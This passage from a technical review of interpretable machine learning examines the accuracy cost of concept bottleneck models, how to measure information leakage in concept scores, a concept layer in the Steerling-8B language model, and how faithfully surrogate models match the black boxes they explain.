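| Shifted test | A CBM classifies 92% of robots correctly if their type of foot appeared in training | It classifies 77% correctly if the type is new |

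The last two rows use results from Skirzyński and colleagues. The 83% is an estimate. They report a standard error of 3.2 points over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of 3.2 × √10 ≈ 10 points across single runs. If the runs are normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

A gap also needs a scale. Two points matter more on a task where the black box barely beats guessing, so it helps to report the share of the black box's advantage that the readable model loses:

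(black box − readable model) / (black box − guessing)

If a black box is 72% accurate, a readable model 70% and guessing 50%, the readable model loses 2 of the 22 percentage points that the black box gains over guessing, or about 9%.

### Three image datasets

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares six concept bottleneck models, all trained on concept labels, with an ordinary network. Three of the bottleneck models pass hard concepts to the head and three pass soft ones. Every model uses a ResNet-50 backbone, and the results are averages over three seeds.

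| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 112 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects) | 20 | 89 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (animals and objects) | 158 | 40 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Readability doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on CUB. But the concept labels were set by majority vote within each species, which almost guarantees that the concepts are enough to identify the species. The black box is also weak for this dataset, since Koh and colleagues' standard network identified 82.5% of the birds in 2020. Alshami and colleagues chose CUB for its concept labels, and don't present their results as a test of how well the models recognise birds.

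PartImageNet is more informative because its concepts are clearly incomplete. They are parts of 11 kinds of animal or object, such as "quadruped head", "quadruped tail" and "car side mirror". Two species of four-legged animal have the same parts, so their concept labels differ only in which parts happen to be visible. If all 158 classes were equally common, someone who knew only the kind of thing in each picture would guess the class correctly 11/158 ≈ 7% of the time. A classification head trained on the true concept labels reached about 12% accuracy.

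The hard models' 9–10% accuracy is therefore close to the best their concepts allow. They score 67 points below the black box. About 65 of those points come from missing concepts, and only two or three come from errors in detecting and combining the concepts they have.

The soft models score about 60 points higher than the classification head given the true concepts. Better detection can't explain this, because a perfect detector would give the head those same true labels. Most of the soft models' accuracy must come from information in the exact score values that the concept names don't describe. A user might see "quadruped head 0.93, quadruped tail 0.71" beside a species name, but the presence of a head and a tail can't have determined the species. The soft models' 75% accuracy, close to the black box's 77%, is therefore evidence that the bottleneck isn't restricting them to the named concepts.

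The highest-scoring soft model is a concept embedding model. Its head receives 640 numbers, compared with 40 in the basic design, which scored 71%. Counting only the concepts would make the two models look equally simple.

The causes of the losses on Pascal-Part are harder to identify without a score for the true concepts. Two of its hard models are versions of Vandenhirtz and colleagues' stochastic model. One makes a separate estimate for each image of how the concepts vary together, and the other uses one estimate for all images. Both detect 96% of concepts correctly, but the first scores 70% and the second 52%. Rounding and missing concepts affect both, so the 18-point difference must have another cause, and Alshami and colleagues note that hard models are difficult to optimise. The benchmark would be even more useful if it included a linear probe and a test of class accuracy on shifted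 data.

### Tasks with a known rule

With real photographs, nobody can be sure which concepts determine the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this by generating pictures of fictional robots and assigning each robot to one of two types by a known rule based on features such as the shape of its feet. They train the models on one set of concepts taken from the rule and on another that annotators might have listed after seeing the training robots. The second set replaces "pointy feet" with six specific foot types. 40% of the test robots have a foot type outside this list, so every foot concept is "no" and the prediction head has no information about whether the feet are pointy.

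An ordinary network scored 88%. The table shows four designs before and after a program corrected every concept, averaged over ten seeds:

| Design | Rule's concepts | Rule's concepts, corrected | Incomplete concepts | Incomplete concepts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM (concepts as probability distributions) | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
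| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

With the right concepts, the basic model is 3.5 points less accurate than the network, but correcting every concept puts it four points ahead. With the incomplete set, it is about ten points behind, and correcting every concept still leaves it about two points behind. The other designs pass extra information from the image to the head, but with the incomplete set, none of them beats the network either.

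Even with the right concepts, the model loses some accuracy, partly because the head learned to rely on the robots' knees, which the detectors recognise no better than chance. Setting the weight on knees to zero made the basic model more accurate before correction. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight when knees kept their weight. A builder who tunes a model without testing corrections may therefore remove the concept that people could most usefully correct.

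Cheaper labels raised the cost. When CLIP labelled the incomplete set of concepts, a label-free CBM scored 71.9%, 16 points below the network.

The Sudoku benchmark shows the opposite result. The models check whether a completed board is valid and may pass it to a person when unsure. Skirzyński and colleagues measured how many boards each model could handle alone while getting 99% of its answers right. The ordinary network handled 2.6% of the boards and the basic CBM handled 79.8%. At a lower image resolution, the figures were 4.3% and 58.8%.

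The CBM was trained on 27 concept labels per board, while the network was trained only on whether the whole board was valid. The benefit may come from the extra labels rather than the readable structure. A stricter comparison would train the black box to predict the 27 concepts as a side task, without making its final answer depend on them. The same control would be useful for the knee X-rays, where the concept models did slightly better than a network trained without concept labels.

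### Tables

Readable models tend to lose less accuracy when the inputs are columns of a table, because no detector has to extract the concepts. An additive model with a few pairwise terms often comes close to boosted trees. Henckaerts and colleagues' price tables did only 0.64% worse than boosted trees, and Eisenberg and colleagues' locally linear method scored 1.1 percentage points below a tabular foundation model.

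Such small gaps can still hide a real loss when outcomes are mostly chance, as with car accidents, or when the reference model is weak. On FICO's credit data, Vidal and colleagues' pruned tree matched a random forest, but the forest had only ten small trees. A well-tuned boosted model would be a harder test and is easy to run on a table of that size.

### A concept layer inside a language model

Language models make the same question much harder to test, because training two large models that differ only in readability is expensive. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It has a concept layer between the main network and the output, and the two were trained together from the start. The layer splits the network's representation h into three parts:

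h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The score of a possible next word y is the dot product of h with that word's output weights W_y, so it splits in the same way:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Each of the first two terms splits into one contribution per concept. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at any position, so a full explanation of one word can have 160 entries plus a remainder.

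To measure the loss in accuracy, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of smaller models, each with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. One kind predicts text from left to right, and the other, like Steerling-8B, fills in masked words. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer shifts the scaling curves by a small, fixed offset, so the penalty does not grow with computing power.

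In the fitted curves for the left-to-right models, the extra error from adding the concept layer shrinks slightly relative to the total as computing power grows. The error falls in proportion to C^(−0.060) without the layer and C^(−0.070) with it, where C is the computing power, so over a thousandfold increase in C the ratio of the second error to the first would fall by about 7%. If these trends continued, the readable model would eventually become more accurate than the plain one. Madsen and colleagues offer a more likely explanation, that the layer puts small models at a disadvantage that fades with size, because it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. The results give no sign that the extra error grows with scale, but they don't establish how large it is at eight billion parameters.

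The benchmark results can't settle that either, because they compare Steerling-8B with other organisations' models:

| Version | Benchmarks | Steerling-8B | Range of similar-sized models | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7 | 51.6% | 48.2–67.3% | 57.8% |
| After instruction training | 6 | 33.6% | 27.9–55.4% | 45.4% |

The Steerling-8B base model's average is about 11% below the others' in relative terms, consistent with the paper's "within approximately 10%". After instruction training, the gap is 26%. Averages also understate differences on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, the base model scored 46.4% and LLaMA3 8B scored 65.4%, so Steerling-8B beat guessing by about half as much as LLaMA3 8B did.

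The concept layer is only one possible cause of these gaps. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also attribute some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to a training schedule that masked too many words and to a shortage of mathematics and code in the training data. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, so a similar score would not put Steerling-8B near the current frontier. Comparing Steerling-8B with a plain version of the same model, trained on the same text, would isolate the concept layer's effect on accuracy.

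### What the remainder means for readability

Each score splits exactly into three parts only because ε is defined as h − k − u, so the parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random. The important quantity is how much of the prediction passes through the named concepts.

Madsen and colleagues measure something broader, which they call concept contribution:

(|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

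Its average was 0.876 for the base model. This counts concepts learned without labels together with the named ones, and it ignores whether the contributions cancel. Three invented words have nearly the same value for very different reasons:

| Word | Named concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Remainder | Total score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 0.88 |
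| B | 0.8 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 0.88 |
| C | 5.0 | −5.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.88 |

Only word A has the explanation a reader would want. Most of word B's score comes from concepts that nobody defined in advance, though someone may be able to name them afterwards. For word C, the concepts' contributions cancel out, so the whole score comes from the remainder.

In an experiment with a smaller model of about a billion parameters, training without the remainder ε lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing scores 25%, so leaving out ε removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The concept contribution rose to its maximum of 1.0, but only because there was no remainder left to count. Madsen and colleagues kept ε in the full model because of the lost accuracy.

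Steerling-8B can show how much each named concept adds to a word's score, which ordinary language models can't do directly. The published figures don't establish that named concepts account for most of its predictions. It would help to report the named concepts' share separately, and to report benchmark scores with ε removed and then with both u and ε removed.

### When to expect a cost

Incomplete concepts cause the largest losses in accuracy, and more training on the same concepts cannot recover them. A builder who has concept labels can find the highest accuracy the concepts allow early on by training a prediction head with the true concept labels as input, as was done on PartImageNet. If that accuracy is too low, the builder can add concepts, or let the predictor also use unnamed information and report how much of the accuracy depends on it.

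Hard rounding reduces accuracy only slightly when the concepts are complete and easy to detect, as on CUB. The loss is larger when the detectors' predictions are often uncertain, because rounding discards their confidence levels. Some of the loss may come from removing leakage, as may have happened in McInerney and colleagues' X-ray study, so a builder shouldn't attribute all of it to readability.

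A very sparse head lowers accuracy, and so does replacing the network's own features with named concepts. In Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, sparsity caused 1.8 of the 4.2 points lost and the named concepts caused the other 2.4. A builder who doesn't test a sparse head on the unnamed features can't tell these losses apart, and might look for better concepts when allowing a few more weights would recover much of the loss.

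The risk of losing accuracy is higher with raw inputs such as pixels, sound and free text than with tables, because the detectors add their own errors. On the Sudoku boards, lowering the image resolution made each detector only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

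## Checking whether concept scores mean what they say

The soft concept models on PartImageNet were far more accurate than their named concepts alone would allow, so their concept scores must have carried other information. This can happen even with a single concept that the encoder always predicts correctly.

Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common bird species using only the concept "striped". Every bird of both species has stripes, but the encoder outputs 0.99 for species A and 0.60 for species B.

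| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| True value of "striped" | 1 | 1 |
| Encoder's score | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Rounded score | 1 | 1 |
| Answer of a head that says A above 0.8 | A | B |

With a cut-off of 0.5 for "present", the encoder labels stripes correctly on every bird. The head also classifies every bird's species correctly, even though both species have stripes. Rounding turns all the scores into 1, which removes the differences the head relied on and reduces its accuracy to chance.

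The extra information in the score is called leakage. It may arise only because species B has fainter stripes, which would make the encoder less certain. Joint training can also push the two scores apart, because that lowers the outcome loss. Either way, someone who reads "striped, 0.60" will take it for doubt about the stripes, when it actually identifies the species. Correcting the score then makes the prediction worse. When a birdwatcher confirms the stripes on a bird of species B, its score rises to 1 and the head's answer changes from right to wrong.

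*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the discovery of leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of the image each concept score depended on, and found that an accurate score can depend on features other than the concept's own. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores let the head use information about the outcome or about other concepts.

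*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) follows Havasi and colleagues (2022) in tracing leakage to incomplete concepts. It adds that ordinary training does nothing to prevent leakage, because the concept loss penalises a score for predicting its concept badly but not for containing other information.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a score reveals about the outcome with what the true concept reveals. The result is the concept-to-label leakage score, or CTL. For a concept with true value c, score ĉ and outcome y,

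CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

H(y) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its uncertainty. I is mutual information, which measures how much of that uncertainty a variable removes. With two equally likely species, H(y) is 1 bit. The score determines the species, so I(ĉ; y) is 1. The true concept is the same for every bird, so I(c; y) is 0. CTL is therefore 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, its maximum. Rounding the scores lowers it to 0. If one bird in ten of each species had the other species' score, CTL would be about 0.53.

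Scores can also leak information about each other. Inter-concept leakage (ICL) applies the same idea to a pair of concepts:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂)/√(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂)/√(H(c₁)H(c₂)))

For example, suppose half of all birds have stripes and half have crests, independently. The "striped" score is 0.99 for striped birds with a crest, 0.90 for striped birds without one, 0.10 for plain birds with a crest, and 0.01 for plain birds without one. The "crest" score is 0.99 for birds with a crest and 0.01 for the rest. Rounding either score to 0 or 1 always gives the correct label, yet the "striped" score can also be used to tell whether a bird has a crest. The "striped" score has 2 bits of entropy, the "crest" score has 1 bit, and their mutual information is 1 bit, so ICL is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

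To test both measures, Parisini and colleagues replaced every concept score with its true value and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell short of that of a head trained on true values. Across eight datasets, this shortfall's correlation with CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and with ICL from 0.41 to 0.86. Ordinary accuracy figures would have missed the shortfall on one artificial dataset. Two models there were both about 99% accurate on concepts and on outcomes, but after full correction, one matched the reference head and the other fell 30 points short.

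They also found that giving the concept loss more weight in joint training reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Giving it too much weight can make the model worse at the task. A head that is too simple for the task can also cause leakage, because the training loss is then lower if the encoder computes part of the answer.

CTL is usually reported as an average, which can hide leakage. If one of 112 concepts completely revealed the species and the others leaked nothing, the average would be only 0.009. Forty scores could together identify the class with an average CTL of 1/40, or 0.025. A builder should therefore report the score for each concept as well.

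Errors in the concept labels also distort CTL. Suppose a concept determines the outcome exactly, but annotators mislabeled a tenth of the positive examples and a tenth of the negative ones. An encoder that detected the concept perfectly would have a CTL of about 0.47, only because it is more accurate than the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues found noisy concept labels in six of the ten datasets researchers use most often for these models.

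Finally, CTL looks at one concept at a time. Two scores might be both high or both low for species A, and one high and one low for species B. Neither score reveals anything alone, but together they settle the species. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring all the scores together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

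A builder can estimate leakage with two classifiers, one that predicts the outcome from the true concepts and one that also receives the concept scores. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. In the striped example, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In tests on artificial data, the estimate generally fell as the researchers reduced the leaked information, and boosted trees were the most reliable classifiers. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage, so small values need caution.

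Debole and colleagues use a measure called LEAK, which relies on concepts that should barely help predict the outcome. For instance, knowing whether a celebrity is young should barely help predict whether they are a man or a woman. If the model's score for "young" predicts this well, the score must contain something besides age. To compute LEAK, they sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the outcome, weakest first. They train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the predicted scores, using the first concept, then the first two, and so on. LEAK is the average amount by which the second classifier outperforms the first, counting negative gaps as zero and rescaled so that its maximum is 1.

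Another control, which requires no estimate of information, is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples so that they no longer describe the inputs, and then retrain the model. If the retrained model still predicts the outcome well, its scores can carry information about the outcome without representing the concepts. This is similar to refitting a model with random words. It shows whether the design allows leakage, but doesn't measure how much the original model leaked.

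### Concepts that ignore the picture

Alshami and colleagues applied CTL and several other tests to the six models in their benchmark. Models with hard concepts leaked almost no information, while those with soft concepts leaked more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part.

A detector can have low leakage and still respond to the wrong part of the picture. The SUB test (Bader et al., 2025) checks for this with synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another. A good detector should pick up the new attribute and not the old one.

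| Model | Concepts | Reports the added attribute | Still reports the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic CBM | soft | 28% | 39% |
| Concept embeddings | soft | 33% | 48% |
| Minimal CBM | soft | 33% | 41% |
| Autoregressive | hard | 34% | 50% |
| Stochastic, one estimate per image | hard | 34% | 48% |
| Stochastic, one estimate for all images | hard | 31% | 49% |

Every model predicted the removed attribute more often than the one that had replaced it. A detector that ignored the image and output "present" at a fixed rate would have predicted both equally often. The models probably recognise the species from the rest of the bird and output its usual attributes. The pictures are synthetic, which may lower the scores, but that alone doesn't explain why the models predicted the absent attribute more often.

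On CUB, where the concept labels describe the species, such a detector could get every concept right. Its CTL would then be zero, because the true labels contain just as much information about the species. The hard models can therefore leak almost nothing and still fail the SUB test.

Alshami and colleagues also tested where in the image each concept score comes from. An attribution method such as Grad-CAM estimates how much each part of an image raises a score. The Energy Pointing Game (EPG) score is the share of this positive attribution that falls inside the region where annotators marked the concept:

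EPG = positive attribution inside the region / all positive attribution

With Grad-CAM, the models' EPG scores were 0.26 to 0.40 on birds, 0.11 to 0.17 on PartImageNet and 0.06 to 0.07 on Pascal-Part. These scores are hard to judge without knowing the size of the regions. If a tail fills 6% of a picture, attribution spread evenly over the picture scores 0.06. The scores also depend on the attribution method. On birds, a variant called Guided Grad-CAM gave 0.53 to 0.68, and the models' ranking under Grad-CAM was unrelated to their ranking under a third method. EPG is therefore better for spotting poor localisation than for choosing between two models.

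Another test deletes concepts from the head's input, starting with the most important, and plots accuracy as they are removed. On the bird data, the area under this curve was 0.47 for the concept embedding model and 0.07 to 0.11 for the others. The concept embedding model relies on so many concepts that a list of the top few would leave out much of what determines its prediction.

### Scores for discovered concepts

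Concepts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or from clustering have no true labels, so none of the leakage measures apply to them. Alshami and colleagues instead test whether a concept responds to one kind of thing. They take the 15 images that score highest for a concept, represent the relevant region of each with a separate vision network, and check whether the regions form distinct clusters. If they do, the concept counts as visually mixed. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, had the smallest share of mixed concepts.

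An older measure uses a language model to describe the same regions and scores how varied the descriptions are. It ranked the Matryoshka models among the most mixed. Alshami and colleagues trust their own measure more, partly because it matches what earlier papers reported about these models. In their user study, both measures agreed to some extent with people's judgements, theirs somewhat more closely.

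They also measure how distinct the directions in an SAE's dictionary are, as 1 minus the average positive cosine between pairs. All three SAE models scored close to 1, but this is weak evidence that the directions are distinct. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.986, and a few exact duplicates in a dictionary of 6,144 directions would hardly change the average.

### One number for the risk of correcting a score

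For models with labelled concepts, Alshami and colleagues combine three results into an intervention risk, where lower is better:

risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

Purity measures whether each true concept matches one score much better than any other. Hard models had a lower risk than soft ones but were often less accurate. The researchers warn that the sum is a heuristic and doesn't replace its parts, and they advise anyone who wants different weights to choose them before testing.

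The warning is justified, because switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM changes the basic model's risk on birds by 0.37 even though the model stays the same. Purity also depends on how common the concepts are. It is the gap between the best and second-best agreement, where agreement is 1/(1 + d) and d is the information that the concept and the score don't share. With d in bits, perfect yes-or-no detectors of independent concepts have a purity of 0.67 if each concept is present half the time, but only 0.36 if each is present 5% of the time. So a dataset with many rare concepts would look risky even with perfect detectors. The main results plot the risk against accuracy, not the outcome of real corrections, so testing corrections directly is a better check for a builder who can do it.

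### Remedies and their price

**Rounding** concept scores to 0 or 1 is the simplest remedy. In Park's tests, a hard model, which uses rounded scores, was less accurate than a soft one by 0.3 percentage points on birds, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. The loss is much larger when the concepts are incomplete, as on PartImageNet. Park's own model also uses binary concepts, but it beat the soft model on birds by almost five points because it learns which concepts occur together.

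Rounding doesn't prevent all leakage. Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei's group also found leakage in hard concepts, though it was weaker. One possible cause is joint training, which can reward an encoder for marking a barely visible crest as present in one species and absent in the other.

Leakage can also occur when a hard model averages its predictions over many random draws of the concepts, as Park's does. In the striped example, the draws would be "striped" 99% of the time for species A and 60% for species B. Suppose the head gives species A a probability of 0.6 when stripes are present and 0.1 when they are absent. The average probability of species A is then 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.60 for members of species A and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 for members of species B, so the model separates the two perfectly. Park reports no leakage in tests of the model, but anyone using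 such a design should check for it.

**An information penalty** discourages the encoder from putting anything except the concept into a score. In the minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues, each yes-or-no concept has a fixed target, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". Training adds random noise to the scores and penalises the squared distance between each score and its target. On the logit scale, the two striped species start at about 4.6 and 0.4. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise masks the small differences that remain.

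To test this, the researchers left out some properties that affect the outcome. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts would. MPI3D consists of simple images whose properties are all known.

| Model | Leaked, MPI3D | Leaked, CIFAR-10 | Leaked, birds | Accuracy, MPI3D | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
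| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Basic CBM | 28.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 92.7% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the strong penalty removed all the leakage, and accuracy fell sharply to the level the concepts alone support. A stochastic model with hard concepts reached almost the same accuracy, 24.2%. The penalty was much less effective on real photographs, removing only about a twentieth of the leaked information on CIFAR-10. On bird photographs, the reduction was within the margin of error. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult on such varied data.

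The penalty may also lower concept accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues report about 96% concept accuracy on birds. In Alshami and colleagues' runs, the same method reached only 72%, while the other models reached 95% or 96%. The two groups used different settings, so a builder should check concept accuracy again after adding the penalty.

**A separate side channel** carries the extra information outside the concept scores. Almudévar and colleagues propose this as future work, using one unlabelled variable alongside the cleaned scores. The residual in a post-hoc CBM is similar. A side channel can let the scores keep their meaning while the model stays accurate, as long as something else, such as the penalty, keeps them clean. But correcting the scores may then have little effect, as happened in earlier CBMs with unlabelled units.

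### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. Few people will use an inaccurate model, however readable it is. On this view, leakage is benign when it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction overwrites.

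The defence applies to models that can store the leaked information outside the concept score, such as in concept embeddings or in unlabelled units beside the concepts. It doesn't cover the striped example, where the leaked information is in the same number as the concept, so setting that number to 1 erases it.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. Let r(x) be the unlabelled part of the representation, and let f now take both the concepts and r(x). The new term is the outcome loss after every concept has its true value:

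L_int = average of ℓ_Y(f(c, r(x)), y)

Because the head already receives the true concepts, r can lower this loss only by adding something they lack. With an ideal head and log loss, the lowest value the term can reach is

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

Training can't change H(y | c), so lowering the loss means raising I(y; r | c), the information r adds about y beyond the concepts. The proof assumes that corrections affect only the concept part. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training will make this true because networks tend to learn simpler solutions.

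The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and compared two models. One had a side channel of 500 unlabelled units alongside the concepts and was trained with the new term. The other was an independently trained CBM with no side channel.

| | 500 unlabelled units and the new term | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUROC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

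The model with extra units also kept improving as a program corrected its concepts, whereas corrections hardly helped it without the new term. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two independent CBMs trained from different random seeds (4.5). Without the new term, only two were the same.

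This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. Parisini and colleagues had already observed that concept embedding models with more leakage may respond better to corrections. They conclude instead that a good response to corrections doesn't rule out hidden information.

The comparison of weights is weaker evidence, because it leaves out the combined effect of the small ones. If the units had similar values, 500 weights of 0.02 could contribute twice as much as five weights of 1. The unlabelled units do seem to matter, since the model with them was 26 points more accurate, although the two models' concept scores were almost equally good.

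Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain an outcome when its concepts are incomplete, whether or not it leaks. That is true of the outcome, but if a head receives only the named concepts and nothing leaks into them, those concepts fully explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. With a side channel, two knee X-rays can have identical scores for every sign and still get different grades. The reader can't tell whether the difference came from a real sign missing from the list or from the clinic's tag in the corner of the image.

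Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. That is a poor reason here, because many people choose a concept model specifically to catch shortcuts. A partial explanation can still be useful if the reader knows how partial it is. One way to measure this is to replace r(x) with its average over the training data and count how many predictions change. The count shows how often predictions depend on the unnamed information, but not what that information is.

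### When the data shift

Corrections that work on familiar data may fail on new data. A correction replaces the concept part of the representation but leaves the leaked part unchanged, and the leaked part may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga cites a 2025 paper on "leakage poisoning", written with colleagues, as evidence that leakage can severely weaken corrections when the data shifts.

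For example, suppose only species A has stripes, and a head with invented weights answers A when this sum is positive:

−1 + 2(striped) + 3r

In the training photographs, r happens to reflect the background. It is 1 for species A, which appears over water, and −1 for species B, which appears over land. A striped bird of species A photographed over water scores −1 + 2 + 3 = 4. Over land, r becomes −1, and if the encoder also misses the stripes, the sum is −1 + 0 − 3 = −4. A birdwatcher can correct "striped" to 1, but this raises the sum only to −2, which is too little to outweigh r, so the answer is still wrong.

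The extra training term doesn't guard against this, because it uses the same photographs in which r was reliable. A builder who expects people to correct scores should test corrections on data that differ from the training set in a known way, such as birds on swapped backgrounds or X-rays from another hospital. If accuracy after correcting every concept is much lower on the shifted data than on data like the training set, even though the true concepts predict the outcome equally well in both, the head is relying on something that the corrections don't change.

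## Checking whether a surrogate is faithful to the original model

A surrogate fitted to ordinary columns such as age and income has no concept scores, so leakage isn't a concern. But the black box it explains stays in use, and the surrogate may describe it wrongly. For example, a rejected borrower might build up savings after reading the surrogate's rules, but this won't improve their chances of getting a loan if savings don't affect the black box's output.

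### What each fidelity measure misses

The average squared difference D between the two models' scores is hard to interpret alone. If D is 0.01 and the black box's scores have a variance of 0.012, a constant guess at the average score would do almost as well as the surrogate. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, by Christopher Burger, therefore compares the surrogate s with a simple reference predictor r:

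skill = 1 − D(s, B) / D(r, B)

Here the skill is 1 − 0.01/0.012 ≈ 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than the reference. An average error can also be small even when a few errors are very large. Seppäläinen and colleagues also report coverage, the share of cases that at least one of their local models matches to within a chosen tolerance. A builder can compute the same share for a single surrogate.

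A small squared difference between the surrogate's score and the original model's doesn't guarantee the same decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 have a squared difference of only 0.0004 but lead to opposite decisions. The additive model that explained 89% of the variance gave a different decision from the original model in two of four cases.

The share of cases in which the surrogate and the black box make the same decision measures fidelity directly, but it can be misleadingly high when one decision is much more common. If the black box rejects 95% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone agrees with it 95% of the time. *Unifying VXAI* describes work that calculates fidelity separately for each class, which would show that this surrogate reproduces none of the approvals.

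High overall agreement can also hide frequent disagreement near the cut-off. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants have black-box scores close to it. If a surrogate matches the black box's decisions on 300 of those 500 and on all the other applicants, it agrees on 98% of applicants overall but on only 60% of the close cases, where a small change could alter the decision. Checking only the close cases would miss disagreements about applicants whom the black box clearly accepts or rejects, so a builder needs both figures.

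All these measures compare outputs on unchanged inputs. A stricter test changes an input from x to x′ and compares the change in the black box's output, B(x′) − B(x), with the change in the surrogate's, s(x′) − s(x). Chlenski and colleagues, who deleted sentences from prompts, summarise the match as a squared correlation. A surrogate whose output always changed by half as much as the black box's, or by the same amount in the opposite direction, would still score 1, so the builder should also report how far apart the two changes are on average.

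### One badly described group

In this invented example, a surrogate agrees with a lender's black box on almost 95% of applicants:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Black box approves | 540 (60%) | 20 (20%) | 560 (56%) |
| Surrogate approves | 540 (60%) | 56 (56%) | 596 (59.6%) |
| Same decision | 882 (98%) | 64 (64%) | 946 (94.6%) |

The surrogate disagrees with the black box on more than a third of group B, always by approving people whom the black box rejects. It also makes the lender look much fairer. The gap between the groups' approval rates is 40 percentage points in the black box and 4 in the surrogate.

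Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that the surrogate's errors account for exactly this difference. Count each wrong approval as +1, each wrong rejection as −1 and each match as 0, then average within each group:

surrogate's gap − black box's gap = average error in A − average error in B

In the example, this is 0.04 − 0.40 = 0 − 0.36. The sign of the errors matters. A surrogate that agreed with the original model on 90% of cases in both groups would still understate the gap by 20 points if all its errors were wrong rejections in A and wrong approvals in B.

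Balagopalan and colleagues then measured how far a surrogate's fidelity fell below its average in the group where it was least faithful. For a neural network predicting who passes the bar exam, the shortfall across five racial groups was 13.5 percentage points with an additive surrogate and 11.5 with a small decision tree. On three other datasets, it was never more than 1.5 points, so a builder can't assume that the gap will be either large or small. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority, and training the trees on equal numbers from each group didn't reliably close the gaps.

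A rule list also divides the data into its own groups, because each rule describes only the cases that meet its conditions. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures fidelity separately for each rule.

### Fidelity holds only for the inputs tested

Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. He fitted a logistic regression as a local surrogate around each of 50 places on the network's decision boundary, then tested each surrogate on new random points from around the same place.

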